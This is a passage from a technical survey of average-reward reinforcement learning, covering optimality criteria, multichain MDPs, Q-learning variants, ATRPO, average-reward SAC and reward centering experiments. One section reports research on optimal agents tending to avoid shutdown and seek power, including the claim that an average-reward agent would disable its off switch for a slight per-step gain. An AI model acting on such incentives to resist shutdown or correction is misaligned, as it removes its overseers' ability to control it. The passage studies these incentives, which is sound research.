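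This caution is partly justified, because Allamigeon and colleagues also constructed problems whose true threshold is nearly that extreme. In one of them, restated for an agent that maximises reward, the agent can stay put and earn nothing, or accept a reward of −1 for a one-in-ten chance of reaching the first rung of a ladder. From each rung it climbs with probability one in ten and otherwise falls back to the start. The top gives a reward of 1 per step forever. With ten states, an attempt succeeds once in a billion tries, so a discounting agent should try only if its horizon is about a billion steps, whereas an average-reward agent keeps trying.

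Bounds of this kind are of little use to an agent that has to learn, because the formulas depend on the common denominator of transition probabilities that the agent does not know. If the agent estimates these probabilities from observed frequencies, the denominator grows with the number of observations and pushes the bound still closer to 1.

A designer who will accept slightly less than the best average needs far less. Suppose that the MDP is communicating, and let H be the difference between the largest and smallest optimal bias. An agent that follows the average-optimal policy has a discounted return of at least g*/(1−γ) − H from any state, where g* is the best gain. The discounted-optimal policy does at least as well from every state. Averaged over its own stationary distribution, its discounted value equals its gain divided by 1−γ, so its gain is at least

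g* − (1−γ)H

In the two-loop problem H is 3.2, so at γ = 0.99 the loss is at most 0.032 per step. Zurek and Chen showed that if the agent can sample any action in any state, this approach with a suitably tuned γ comes within ε of the best average reward, using a number of samples per state-action pair that grows roughly as H/ε². They also proved that no sampling plan fixed in advance can improve on this by more than a constant factor in the worst case.

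*Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies the same theory to training language models. It treats each problem given to the model as a separate episodic task and shows that, for any finite collection of problems, a single γ below 1 is close enough to 1 for discounted-optimal policies to be Blackwell-optimal on all of them. These policies are then also optimal without discounting. The result guarantees that such a γ exists, but not that a given value, such as 0.999, is high enough.

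### One-off damage

An average-reward agent is patient, which is attractive, but it also gives no weight to any finite loss. Suppose an agent earns 1.00 per step as long as it leaves its surroundings alone, but can damage them for a one-time loss of 1,000 and earn 1.01 per step afterwards. The average-reward agent does the damage, because 1.01 is more than 1.00. For a discounted agent, the extra 0.01 per step is worth 0.01/(1−γ), which exceeds 1,000 only if γ is above 0.99999. At γ = 0.999 it is worth 10, so the agent leaves its surroundings alone.

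With one-minute steps, the average-reward agent recovers the reward lost to the damage in 100,000 minutes, or about 69 days. For a system that will run for twenty years, accepting the damage may be the right choice, and the discounted agent's refusal may be the error. But the average-reward agent would make the same choice if the damage lost it a billion units of reward, which would take about 190,000 years to recover at 0.01 a minute. The criterion does not compare the recovery time with how long the system will actually run.

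Discounting does not reliably prevent such damage either. If the loss of 1,000 comes 2,000 steps after the action that causes it, an agent with γ = 0.99 values it at about 0.000002 and takes the extra 0.01 per step. Since an average-reward agent also overlooks any damage that stops, a designer who wants to rule the damage out regardless of the reward needs to limit the total damage.

### Bias optimality and the finer criteria

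A different weakness appears if the agent in the example earns 1.00 per step whether or not it has done the damage. The harmless and destructive policies then have the same gain, so both are average-optimal, and an algorithm that checks only the gain may return either. The two policies differ in bias, which is 0 for the harmless one and −1,000 for the destructive one.

A bias-optimal policy has the highest bias among the policies with the highest gain. According to Solms, policy iteration for average reward can first maximise the gain and then improve the bias by changing what the agent does in states it passes through only on the way to its long-run behaviour. Bias optimality doesn't always favour earlier rewards. An agent that receives 1 now and nothing afterwards has the same gain and bias as one that receives its only reward, also 1, on the next step, but every discounted agent prefers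 the earlier reward.

A whole series of criteria closes such gaps one at a time. It starts from the fact that near γ = 1 a policy's value is a series in the interest rate ρ = (1−γ)/γ:

v(s) = c₋₁/ρ + c₀ + c₁ρ + c₂ρ² + …

The first coefficient is the gain, the second differs from the bias by an amount that depends only on the gain, and later ones reflect finer differences in the timing of rewards. A policy is n-discount optimal if no other policy beats it when we compare their coefficients in order, up to cₙ. Equivalently, the gap between its discounted value and the best possible one, divided by (1−γ)ⁿ, must go to 0 as γ approaches 1.

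| Criterion | n | What must shrink to zero as γ approaches 1 | A difference it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average-optimal | −1 | (1−γ) × shortfall | A single loss of any finite size |
| Bias-optimal | 0 | Shortfall | A reward of 1 now or one step later |
| 1-discount optimal | 1 | Shortfall ÷ (1−γ) | Still finer differences in timing |
| Blackwell-optimal | Every n | The shortfall is exactly zero near γ = 1 | None that a discount factor near 1 would reveal |

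Veinott proved in 1969 that a policy is Blackwell-optimal exactly when it passes every test in the series. Allamigeon and colleagues add that in an MDP with k states, the tests up to n = k − 2 are enough, and that if the transitions are deterministic, on the order of √k tests are enough.

Naik and colleagues distinguished two ways to "let γ go to 1". The first takes the limit of (1−γ) times each policy's discounted value and then picks the best policy. This yields average optimality, which leaves ties between policies with the same average reward. The second finds the best policy for each γ and tracks it as γ approaches 1. This yields a Blackwell-optimal policy, which breaks those ties.

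None of these refinements changes the optimal policy in the original example, where the damage raises reward by 0.01 per step. They compare bias only between policies with equal gain, so the destructive policy is also bias-optimal and Blackwell-optimal. Short-run rewards now break ties, but any permanent increase in reward per step still outweighs any finite loss.

### Decisions that cannot be undone

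A policy's gain can depend on where the agent starts, as in Naik's example of two separate groups of states. How the states connect determines whether the best achievable gain also depends on the starting state. Under a given policy, a recurrent class is a set of states that the agent never leaves once it enters, and it keeps revisiting every one of them. Transient states are those the agent eventually leaves for good.

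| Type of MDP | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unichain | Every policy has a single recurrent class, possibly with some transient states | The data centre |
| Communicating | From any state, some policy reaches any other | A robot that can move between two rooms or stay in either |
| Weakly communicating | Communicating, apart from states that are transient under every policy | The same robot, starting in a packing crate |
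| Multichain | The general case, in which a policy may have several recurrent classes | A robot that can go down a slope but not back up |

The two-room robot is communicating but not unichain, because the policy "stay where you are" has one recurrent class in each room. That policy's gain depends on the starting room, but the best gain is the same from both rooms because a robot in the worse room can walk to the better one. In the first three types, the best gain is a single number and the Bellman equation given above is enough. Checking which type an MDP belongs to can be hard. Grand-Clément and Petrik cite a proof that deciding whether an MDP is unichain is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast in all cases, even when every probability is known.

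*Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs* (Yu and Heidt, 2026) argues that essentially any real system with irrevocable decisions is multichain, and gives the example of a robot that descends a steep slope or damages its components on a risky route. Suppose the robot earns 1 per step on a plateau. Descending earns 5 once and then 0.5 per step in the valley for ever. The best gain is 1 from the plateau and 0.5 from the valley.

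One Bellman equation no longer suffices. Each of the two regions has its own arbitrary constant in the bias, so one may set the bias to zero in both. The right-hand side of the equation on the plateau is then 1 for staying and 5 for descending, and the robot goes down. The remedy is an equation that comes first and concerns the gain alone:

g(s) = maxₐ Σ p(s′|s, a) g(s′)

On the plateau, staying keeps a gain of 1 and descending leads to a gain of 0.5, so only staying satisfies the extra equation. The original equation, with g(s) in place of g, then determines the choice among the remaining actions. If the best gain is the same in every state, every action satisfies the extra equation, so it has no effect.

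Under a discount the robot descends whenever γ is below about 0.89. Above that it stays, so here the average-reward criterion is more careful. Under this criterion, no repeated risk of a permanent loss is small enough to ignore. Take a path that earns 1 per step and carries a small chance ε of a fall on each step, after which the robot earns nothing more. If ε is zero, the gain is 1. If ε is one in a million, the gain is zero, because the robot eventually falls. A very small change in policy can therefore make the average reward jump, a difficulty that Grand-Clément and Petrik mention for methods that improve policies by small steps. With γ = 0.99, the same change in ε only lowers the discounted value from 100 to 99.99. At that discount the robot would even choose a path that earns 1 per step with a one-in-a-thousand risk of a fall on every step over a safe path that earns 0.9 per step.

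This matters for neural network policies, which usually give every action at least a tiny probability. If one available action leads over the edge, a robot following any such policy eventually falls. All these policies then have a gain of zero, so the average reward cannot rank them. Learning is also harder. Yu and Heidt point out that a single run may not provide data from all relevant parts of a multichain MDP. For example, a robot that explores the valley cannot return.

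### Where average-optimal policies tend to end up

Shutdown is an especially important irreversible state because designers may want to be able to shut an agent down. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) asked whether optimal agents would tend to avoid shutdown for most goals. Some writers had predicted that they would, while others had dismissed the idea as projecting human instincts onto machines.

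The model is a finite MDP without a reward function, so its results are about "most" reward functions. Each policy has a long-run distribution of time over states, and an average-optimal policy is one whose distribution gives the highest average reward. Permuting a reward function reassigns the same rewards among the states. A claim holds for most reward functions if, for every reward function, at least as many of its permutations support the claim as contradict it.

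The main theorem compares two sets of long-run distributions. Suppose that swapping some states turns the smaller set into part of the larger one, and that neither set shares any states with the remaining distributions that could be uniquely best for some reward function. Then for most reward functions an average-optimal policy is at least as likely to end up in the larger set. The proof pairs each reward function that makes the smaller set better with one that makes the larger set better, obtained by swapping the rewards of the matching states.

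A corollary is that, for most reward functions, average-optimal policies do not settle in any given state where the agent could remain for ever, provided there is at least one other such state. Suppose an agent can go to one of three rooms and stay there, or shut down. If the four final states have different rewards, shutdown has the highest in only a quarter of the ways to assign those rewards to the states. Agents may still pass through a given state on the way to another, but they cannot leave shutdown, so in such environments average-optimal policies tend to avoid it altogether. Turner and colleagues give Pac-Man as an example. Being caught leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive keeps thousands of long-run patterns possible, so even with rewards quite unlike the game's score, it is usually better not to be caught at once.

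This theorem depends heavily on the average-reward criterion. Only the final states need to match, because the average ignores everything earned on the way. Turner and colleagues also proved a version for every discount factor, but it requires one action's entire set of possible futures, step by step, to contain a copy of the other's, a condition they describe as hard to satisfy. If γ is zero and all states draw their rewards from the same distribution, an action that leads towards many options is no more likely to be best than one that leads towards few. For γ close to 1, they offered a conjecture about the accumulation of resources and left the link to average optimality for later work. By the same reasoning as in the damage example, a one-off penalty, however large, will not deter an average-reward agent from disabling its off switch if staying on earns even slightly more per step than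 being off.

The action that keeps more options open is not always optimal. Turner and colleagues define an agent's power in a state as, roughly, the best value it could achieve from there, averaged over many possible reward functions. In one small example, with rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the action that leads to more power (0.75 versus 0.67) has only a one-third probability of being optimal, because it is a detour for most goals.

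The theorems cover only finite, fully observed MDPs and exactly optimal policies, which limits what they show about real systems. Irregular randomness in the environment can also break the symmetry they need. Turner and colleagues state that the results do not prove that superintelligent agents would seek power. Another weakness is that the theorems count all permutations of the reward function equally, as if nobody had chosen it, whereas designers try to choose a good one. Turner and colleagues reply that a reward function without bad incentives may be hard to specify, which is plausible but is not part of the theorems.

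Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, went further and wrote that the theorems suggest an intelligent agent "would very probably resist correction". That conclusion also assumes that most agents' goals conflict with human ones. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends the argument from optimal policies to a wide range of decision procedures whose goals one can redirect by changing a parameter. It also quantifies the tendency to keep options open. The share of parameter settings that lead an agent to do so grows with the number of options at stake.

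## Algorithms that maximise average reward, and how they compare in experiments

The average-reward Bellman equation contains two kinds of unknown, the best gain and the bias of each state, and an agent that doesn't know the transition probabilities has to estimate both from experience. Most algorithms for this are modified versions of Q-learning. The usual discounted form stores an estimate Q(s, a) of the value of each action in each state. After the agent takes action A in state S, receives reward R and arrives in state S′, the algorithm computes the temporal-difference error

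δ = R + γ maxₐ Q(S′, a) − Q(S, A)

The error δ is the gap between the old estimate and a new one based on the reward and the value of the next state. The algorithm then adds αδ to Q(S, A), where the step size α is a fraction such as 0.1.

Simply setting γ to 1 does not work in a continuing task, because the estimates then absorb one more reward on every step and can grow without limit. Average-reward versions therefore subtract an estimate of the average reward, R̄, from each reward:

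δ = R − R̄ + maxₐ Q(S′, a) − Q(S, A)

If R̄ is correct, the estimates stop growing and settle at each action's bias plus a constant. The algorithms differ mainly in how they obtain R̄.

### Three ways to estimate the average reward

Schwartz's R-learning keeps R̄ as a separate number with its own step size. It moves R̄ in the direction of δ, but only after steps on which the agent took the action it currently rates highest. The agent also takes random actions now and then to test whether they work better, and this restriction keeps them from distorting the estimate.

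RVI Q-learning, which Abounadi, Bertsekas and Borkar introduced in 1998, is named after relative value iteration, an older planning method. It computes R̄ from its own Q table with a fixed function f(Q), rather than keeping a separate estimate. In the simplest case, f(Q) is the current value of one chosen state-action pair, called the reference. This works because the biases are determined only up to an additive constant, so there is always one solution in which the value of the reference pair equals the best gain.

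*Differential Q-learning* comes from *Learning and Planning in Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes*. It keeps a separate R̄ and updates it after every step, including random ones, with the same error that it uses for the values:

R̄ ← R̄ + ηαδ

where η is a positive constant. The data centre with two fan settings shows the rule at work. Let α = 0.5, which is large but makes the changes visible, let η = 0.2, and start every estimate at zero.

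| Minute | State and action | Reward | Next state | Error δ | New Q for that action | New R̄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Normal, low fans | 1 | Normal | 1 − 0 + 0 − 0 = 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 2 | Normal, low fans | 1 | Hot | 1 − 0.1 + 0 − 0.5 = 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.14 |
| 3 | Hot, high fans | −2.25 | Normal | −2.25 − 0.14 + 0.7 − 0 = −1.69 | −0.845 | −0.029 |
| 4 | Normal, high fans (random choice) | 0.75 | Normal | 0.75 + 0.029 + 0.7 − 0 = 1.479 | 0.74 | 0.119 |

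In minute 3 the reward is 2.39 below the estimated average, but the error is only −1.69 because the system has moved back to a state the agent already values at 0.7. After minute 4 the agent wrongly rates high fans slightly above low fans in a normal minute (0.74 against 0.70). More experience will correct this, and R̄ will approach the best gain of 0.675.

R-learning with a step size of 0.1 for R̄ gives the same numbers for the first three minutes. In minute 4 it leaves R̄ at −0.029, because the agent chose its action at random. RVI Q-learning with "normal, low fans" as its reference has R̄ = 0.5 from the end of minute 1 onwards. If the reference is "hot, low fans", R̄ stays at zero throughout, because the agent never chose low fans when hot. Even an agent that has learned the best policy and chooses at random one minute in ten would make that choice only about once in 200 minutes.

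*Learning and Planning in Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* tested how much the choice of reference state-action pair matters in RVI Q-learning. In its queuing task, an agent controls access to ten servers by accepting or rejecting the customer at the head of the queue. Each customer has a priority of 1, 2, 4 or 8, which is also the reward for accepting them. Each algorithm ran 30 times for 80,000 steps, with random actions 10% of the time. Average reward typically rose from about 2.2 per step, the result of accepting everyone, to about 2.6, and the best possible was close to 2.7. Differential Q-learning did well across a broad range of α and η. RVI Q-learning did equally well with its best reference, but its results varied widely across the 88 possible pairs. Good references were pairs that a good policy visits often, such as accepting a top-priority customer when two servers are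 free. Bad ones involved all ten servers being free, which rarely happens.

To choose a good reference, a designer has to know roughly what a good policy does, which is what the agent is supposed to learn. This is a fair argument for differential Q-learning, but it rests on one small task. The experiment included no discounted algorithm, and its main measure was the reward averaged over all of training, which reflects speed of learning more than the quality of the final policy.

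An agent that explores can underestimate the best policy's average reward if it averages the rewards it receives. In the data centre, an agent that follows the best policy but acts at random 10% of the time collects 0.658 per minute, so a running average would settle there, below the 0.675 that the best policy earns. Using the temporal-difference error to update the estimate R̄ avoids this problem. When Q and R̄ solve the Bellman equation, the error averages zero for every state-action pair, so it does not matter how often the agent visits each pair.

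Each step of differential Q-learning changes R̄ by η times the change in one table entry, so if everything starts at zero, R̄ always equals η times the sum of the table. After minute 4 that is 0.2 × (0.7 − 0.845 + 0.74) = 0.119. Differential Q-learning is therefore RVI Q-learning with f set to η times the sum of the table, and its convergence proof relies on this equivalence. The relation also fixes the constant that the Bellman equation leaves open. In the data centre the table must end up with a sum of 0.675/0.2 = 3.375, which puts "normal, low fans" at 2.79. A different η would shift every entry by the same amount without changing the choice of action.

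### The missing contraction

Convergence proofs for discounted Q-learning rely on the contraction described earlier. Without γ, two value estimates that differ by a constant never get closer, but adding a constant to every value does not change which action is chosen. One can therefore ignore the constant by measuring distance with the span, which is the largest difference between the two estimates minus the smallest.

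But the span may not shrink either. Suppose a system swaps between states A and B on every step, and two guesses differ by 1 in A and by 0 in B. Each update swaps these differences, so the span stays at 1 forever. An old remedy is to make the system "lazy", so that on each step it stays where it is with probability one half. After one update, the guesses then differ by one half in both states, and the span is zero. This change doesn't affect the best average reward or the best actions.

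Making the system lazy does not solve the problem completely. In a lazy loop of four states, differences of 1, 1, 0, 0 become 1, ½, 0, ½ after one update, so the span is still 1. It falls to ½ only after the second update. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Achieving ε⁻² Dependence for Average-Reward Q-Learning with a New Contraction Principle*, dealt with this by using a measure of distance that takes into account the spans the differences could still have up to K steps later. K is the longest expected time, under any policy, to reach a certain reference state. Under this measure, every update of the lazy system is a contraction.

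This gives a bound on how much data a lazy version of Q-learning needs. To estimate every difference between action values to within ε, and find a policy whose average reward is within ε of the best, the number of samples grows as 1/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors. Earlier analyses of average-reward Q-learning that did not assume a contraction from the outset had bounds of 1/ε⁶ and 1/ε⁹. The result also covers an agent that learns from one continuous run and cannot sample states at will.

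The bound treats everything except ε and the number of states and actions as constant, and the constants may be huge. The new distance is defined using a factor β = (1 − 1/(K·2ᴷ))^(1/(K+1)), which is already about 0.99999 for K = 10, where a value of 1 would mean no contraction. The proof also assumes that some state is reachable from every other state under every deterministic policy. This holds for the data centre, which overheats sooner or later whatever the operator does, but not for the robot with two rooms, which can stay in either room for ever.

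Proving that an algorithm eventually converges takes weaker assumptions than bounding the number of samples it needs. Yu, Wan and Sutton (2025), in *Average-reward reinforcement learning in semi-Markov decision processes via relative value iteration*, proved eventual convergence for RVI Q-learning in any finite weakly communicating problem, which includes the two-room robot. They also reported a gap in earlier proofs that the estimates stay bounded. The original analysis of RVI Q-learning relied on an unproved assertion, and the later work on differential Q-learning gave an incorrect argument. Yu, Wan and Sutton closed the gap in a companion paper, so the algorithms do converge, but the published justification was incomplete for more than twenty years.

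Their result also covers actions that take different lengths of time. Suppose that a delivery robot can choose between a job that pays 3 and takes 2 minutes, and one that pays 10 and takes 8 minutes. The short job earns 1.5 a minute and the long one 1.25, although the long one pays more per decision. The Bellman equation handles this by charging each action the average reward for every minute it takes:

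q(s, a) = r(s, a) − t(s, a) · g + Σ p(s′|s, a) maxₐ′ q(s′, a′)

where t(s, a) is the expected duration. With g = 1.5, the short job is worth 3 − 3 = 0 and the long one 10 − 12 = −2. The learning algorithm doesn't know the durations, so it keeps a running average T(S, A) of those it has observed, and uses the error

δ = [R + maxₐ Q(S′, a) − Q(S, A)] / T(S, A) − f(Q)

Yu and colleagues allow a much wider choice of f than before. The main requirement is that f increases whenever the same amount is added to every value, which pushes the estimates back down when they drift upwards. These guarantees hold for tables of values, but neural networks need other arguments, and the best-developed ones are for methods that change a policy directly.

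### Changing a policy in small steps

The advantage of an action is the amount by which it beats the policy's normal behaviour in that state:

adv(s, a) = r(s, a) − g + Σ p(s′|s, a) h(s′) − h(s)

where g and h are the gain and bias of the current policy π. Zhang and Ross (2021), in *On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Average-Reward Criterion*, start from an exact formula for the difference in gain between π and any new policy π′:

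g(π′) − g(π) = Σₛ d′(s) Σₐ π′(a|s) adv(s, a)

where d′ is the stationary distribution of the new policy. Suppose the data centre always runs its fans low, with a gain of 0.5, and the operator considers high fans in hot minutes. The advantage of high fans there is −2.25 − 0.5 + (0.9 × 0.83 − 0.1 × 4.17) + 4.17 = 1.75. The new policy spends a tenth of its time hot, so the gain rises by 0.175 to 0.675, as before.

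The awkward part is d′, because the agent has data only from the old policy, which spends a sixth of its time hot. With the old shares the predicted improvement is 0.29, which is too optimistic. For a very small change the error disappears. Advantages average to zero under the current policy, so a slight shift in the state shares has no first-order effect, and the gradient of the average reward is

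∇g = Σₛ d(s) Σₐ π(a|s) adv(s, a) ∇log π(a|s)

The second term in Dewanto and Gallagher's formula, which measures how the share of time spent in each state changes, drops out when undiscounted advantages replace discounted values. An agent can then estimate the whole formula from its own experience.

For larger changes, Zhang and Ross proved a lower bound on the improvement. It equals the prediction from the old shares minus a penalty that grows with the size of the policy change and with Kemeny's constant, the average number of steps the system takes to reach a state drawn at random from its stationary distribution. If the operator runs the fans high in a fraction x of hot minutes, the improvement is at least 0.29x − 0.97x², which is positive for x below 0.3 and largest at 0.15. Switching completely would be best, but the bound does not guarantee any improvement from doing so. Such algorithms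 therefore change the policy in small steps, and need smaller ones when the system settles slowly.

The corresponding bound for discounted return underlies trust region policy optimization (TRPO), which Schulman and colleagues published in 2015. TRPO collects data with the current policy, then makes the change with the largest estimated advantage while limiting how far the action probabilities move. The bound's penalty contains 1/(1−γ)². Zhang and Ross showed that when the bound is rescaled to apply to average reward, it goes to minus infinity as γ approaches 1 and so guarantees nothing.

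ATRPO, an average-reward version of TRPO, keeps TRPO's update but changes its inputs. Its neural network estimates the bias instead of discounted values. The algorithm subtracts the average reward in each batch of data from every reward in that batch and applies no discount. If a simulated robot falls during training, it receives a penalty of 100 and continues from a random starting position.

### ATRPO against TRPO

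Zhang and Ross compared the two algorithms on three tasks where the aim is to make a body in the MuJoCo physics simulator run as fast as possible. The bodies, from easiest to hardest, are HalfCheetah, Ant and Humanoid. Each agent trained for 10 million steps, with ten random seeds. A test run ended when the body fell or after 1,000 steps (10,000 in a second test), and its score was the total undiscounted reward.

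Zhang and Ross ran TRPO with several discount factors and compared ATRPO with the best TRPO result on each task. TRPO matched ATRPO on HalfCheetah but did much worse on Ant and Humanoid. On Humanoid, ATRPO scored 50.1% higher in the short test and 913% higher in the long one. TRPO's best discount factor on Humanoid was 0.95, which gives an effective horizon of 20 steps. With that discount factor, a fall 100 steps ahead has a weight of 0.6%.

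ATRPO's 913% higher score on Humanoid, about ten times TRPO's, comes almost entirely from staying upright longer. In the ten long test runs, the ATRPO agent always lasted the full 10,000 steps, while the TRPO agent fell after 883 steps on average, and before about step 450 in half the runs. ATRPO therefore lasted about 11 times as long, slightly more than the ratio of the scores, and Zhang and Ross also note that its speed was slightly lower. One would hope for this kind of improvement from an objective that gives weight to distant rewards. But because the test stops at the first fall, it doesn't measure the reward per step in a task that continues after falls, which ATRPO is designed to maximise.

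Zhang and Ross tuned TRPO's discount factor for each task, which gave it an advantage in that respect. They compared only one pair of algorithms, on three tasks. Both algorithms learn only from fresh data. Many newer methods reuse stored experience, and at the time these had no average-reward version that did well on the harder-to-control bodies.

### An average-reward version of soft actor-critic

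Soft actor-critic (SAC) is one of the strongest discounted algorithms for controlling simulated robots. It stores past experience and reuses it many times. It also pays the agent a small bonus for keeping its actions random, which helps it explore and makes the resulting policy more robust. Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025), in *Average-Reward Soft Actor-Critic*, replaced the target that SAC's value network tries to match with

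R − θ + Q(S′, A′) − (1/β) log [π(A′|S′) / π₀(A′|S′)]

Here π₀ is a reference policy, usually one that gives every action equal probability, the last term is the randomness bonus, 1/β sets its weight, and θ is an estimate of the average reward including the bonus. There is no discount factor γ, so the algorithm maximises average reward plus the bonus, which is a slightly different goal from maximising average reward alone.

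Two other changes deal with problems that discounting normally hides. The values are determined only up to a constant, so they can drift. To prevent this, the algorithm keeps subtracting the value at one fixed point, where the state and the action are both zero, which is another form of the reference pair in RVI Q-learning. The penalty for falling is about ten times the average reward in recent data, rather than a fixed 100, so that it stays in proportion to the rewards.

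The estimate θ is the weakest part of the design. It follows the average reward in batches of stored experience, much of which comes from earlier and usually worse policies. As explained above, this average may differ from the current policy's. Subtracting the value at a fixed point probably offsets much of the error.

Adamczyk and colleagues tested the algorithm on six MuJoCo tasks with 20 seeds each, against three other average-reward algorithms, ATRPO, APO and ARO-DDPG. Their algorithm learned fastest and reached the highest scores, and none of the others meaningfully solved Walker2d, Ant or Humanoid. The paper reports learning curves but no table of scores. The other three algorithms don't use a randomness bonus, so the experiment shows the value of building on SAC rather than that of average reward. They also ran with settings from their own papers, although the tasks were a newer version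 with different reward functions.

A side experiment in the paper compared average-reward and discounted SAC on Swimmer, where a chain of links has to propel itself forward. Ordinary SAC did poorly with the usual γ of 0.99. It solved the task after careful tuning of γ, but its performance remained very sensitive to the choice. The average-reward version did well with no discount factor to tune. In results given in an appendix, it also beat discounted SAC on the other environments in that comparison. The team learned of RVI-SAC, another average-reward version of SAC, only after submitting the paper and did not compare the two.

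### Reward centering

A much smaller change keeps the discount but borrows the main idea. As γ nears 1, the part of a discounted value that is the same in every state, g/(1−γ), becomes much larger than the differences between states. In the data centre with low fans, this shared part is 500 at γ = 0.999, while the two states' values differ by about 5, so a neural network has to estimate values near 500 with an error well below 5.

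Reward centering removes the large part by subtracting an estimate of the average reward from each reward. In *Reward Centering*, Naik and colleagues use the error

δ = R − R̄ + γ maxₐ Q(S′, a) − Q(S, A)

and update R̄ exactly as differential Q-learning does. With γ = 1 the two algorithms are identical. With η = 0 and R̄ = 0 the rule is ordinary Q-learning, so centering fills the gap between the discounted and the average-reward algorithm. In the three-state loop described earlier, raising γ from 0.8 to 0.99 moves the centred value of A only from 1.15 to 1.01.

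The estimate R̄ does not have to be exact. An error of k shifts all values by k/(1−γ), which slows learning but does not change the best policy. Ordinary Q-learning is the case where R̄ is always zero. A better estimate helps more, but the running average of rewards can be far off when the agent learns about one policy while following another. In a test with seven states in a row, the policy being evaluated earned 0.25 per step, but the agent collected its data with a policy that went right, towards the larger reward, 70% of the time. The running average converged to about 0.5, while the estimate based on temporal-difference errors came much closer to 0.25.

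Centering also protects against the effect of adding a constant to every reward. In a continuing task, this leaves the ranking of policies by average reward unchanged but raises every discounted value by the constant divided by 1−γ. At γ = 0.99, for example, adding 8 to each reward raises every value by 800. In an episodic task, however, adding a constant does change the problem. If an agent in a maze receives −1 per step until it exits, subtracting the average makes every reward 0, and the agent no longer has any reason to exit quickly.

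Naik and colleagues mainly tested centering on the queuing task, with 50 runs, and on three small control problems, with 15 to 50 runs each. In PuckWorld the agent pushes a puck to changing targets, in Pendulum it keeps a pendulum upright, and in Catch it moves a crate to catch falling fruit. They tried γ from 0.5 to 0.999, and also γ = 1 with centering. Without centering, performance on the queuing task, PuckWorld and Pendulum either rose with γ and then fell, or simply fell at large γ. With centering, performance stayed good up to γ = 1. In the queuing task at γ = 0.999, the values learned by ordinary Q-learning had a magnitude of about 1,434, against 0.51 with centering. On Catch, ordinary Q-learning did well even with large γ until Naik and colleagues subtracted 2 from every reward. They also tried centering with PPO, a widely used successor of TRPO, on six MuJoCo tasks with ten runs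 each. In these results, which they call preliminary, centering gave slight improvements on all six tasks, most clearly on Humanoid.

The tasks were small, and the largest neural-network experiments in the main study used Pendulum and Catch. The claim that performance does not suffer even at γ = 1 therefore needed testing on harder problems.

### Continuing tasks with and without resets

That test is from *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu, 2025). They built 21 continuing tasks, fifteen from MuJoCo and six from Atari video games, and ran each algorithm ten times per task. On the MuJoCo tasks they tested four discounted algorithms, PPO, SAC, DDPG and TD3. All scores are average reward per step, which suits tasks that never end. They report changes as percentages of the algorithm's advantage over a random policy, so a loss of more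 than 100% means the agent did worse than random.

Among the tasks with automatic restarts, raising the discount factor hurt performance most on Humanoid. The table shows how the final average reward on Humanoid changed when γ rose from 0.99, or when 100 was added to every reward and then subtracted from the score.

| Algorithm | γ = 0.999, no centering | γ = 0.999, centred | γ = 1, centred | Rewards +100, no centering | Rewards +100, centred |
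|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG | −75% | −3% | −3% | −106% | −3% |
| TD3 | −53% | −13% | −1% | −132% | −8% |
| SAC | −68% | −9% | −10% | −114% | −3% |
| PPO | −42% | −7% | −9% | −46% | −2% |

Centering removes nearly all of the performance loss caused by adding a constant to the rewards and most of the loss caused by a large γ. It removed more of the loss from a large γ in the small tasks of *Reward Centering*, and Wan and colleagues conclude that tuning γ may still be worthwhile. For example, on a version of Ant that never restarts, raising γ to 0.999 reduced SAC's performance by 41% both with and without centering.

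Centering also helped when γ was not unusually large. The average improvement over the fifteen MuJoCo tasks was 51% for DDPG, 22% for TD3, 158% for SAC and 9% for PPO. SAC's average depends almost entirely on a 2,273% improvement on Swimmer, and is 7% without that task. The comparison also favoured centering, because Wan and colleagues tried fifteen combinations of discount factor and centering step size for the centred algorithms but only two discount factors for the plain ones, and reported the best result for each. Of the three ways they tested to estimate the average reward, the one based on temporal-difference errors did best overall. The running average did surprisingly well despite its theoretical flaw, and using a set of reference pairs helped in some tasks and hurt in others.

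Wan and colleagues did not test ATRPO or any other algorithm designed for average reward. But a centred algorithm with γ = 1 is in effect an average-reward algorithm, so their data allow a fairly clean comparison between discounting and not discounting, with everything else the same. In the ten MuJoCo tasks where restarts were possible, going from γ = 0.99 to γ = 1 changed the result by less than 10% in 32 of the 40 task-algorithm pairs. Six of the others got worse and two got better.

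This suggests that much of the benefit in these experiments came from subtracting the average, and little from removing the discount. The discount could still matter on other tasks. A running robot probably gains little from planning beyond the 100 steps that γ = 0.99 allows, and these tasks contain nothing like cooling the data centre overnight for the next afternoon. None of the five sets of experiments tests a large problem with important consequences far beyond the usual horizon, where average reward should help most, and none trains a language-model agent.

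The absence of restarts turned out to be a bigger obstacle than discounting. In five of the MuJoCo tasks, the agent runs for 3 million steps without ever being reset. SAC, TD3 and DDPG all failed to learn a reasonable policy in most runs on Swimmer, on the never-ending version of Ant, and on a task where a humanoid lying on the ground has to stand up. When Wan and colleagues added a small chance of a random restart on each step, SAC's result with the best of three restart probabilities improved by 1,384% on Swimmer, 150% on Ant and 201% on the humanoid task.

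They found two causes. The humanoid got stuck close to the ground and explored too little to get up, although getting up was possible. In Swimmer, the angle of the front tip has no limit. Over the first million steps of one run it drifted from 0 to −50 radians, about eight full turns, so the network kept receiving inputs it had never seen. Wrapping the angle into a single turn, which doesn't change the physics, improved SAC by 1,027% and DDPG by 1,608%. Neither cause depends on the choice between average and discounted reward, so an average-reward algorithm would face both.

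Restarts also change which policy is best. In Wan and colleagues' version of Humanoid, the simulator puts the robot back on its feet when it is about to fall and gives a penalty of 10. An agent trained on this continuing task with SAC earned 8.01 per step and triggered 164 restarts in 10,000 steps. One trained on the episodic version, where a fall ends the episode, earned 6.16 per step when tested on the continuing task and triggered 1.4 restarts over the same number of steps. The penalties reduced the first agent's reward by only 0.16 per step, much less than it gained by running more recklessly. Falling more often was therefore better under this objective, but it would be hard to call this a success if the robot were real and a fall broke something.

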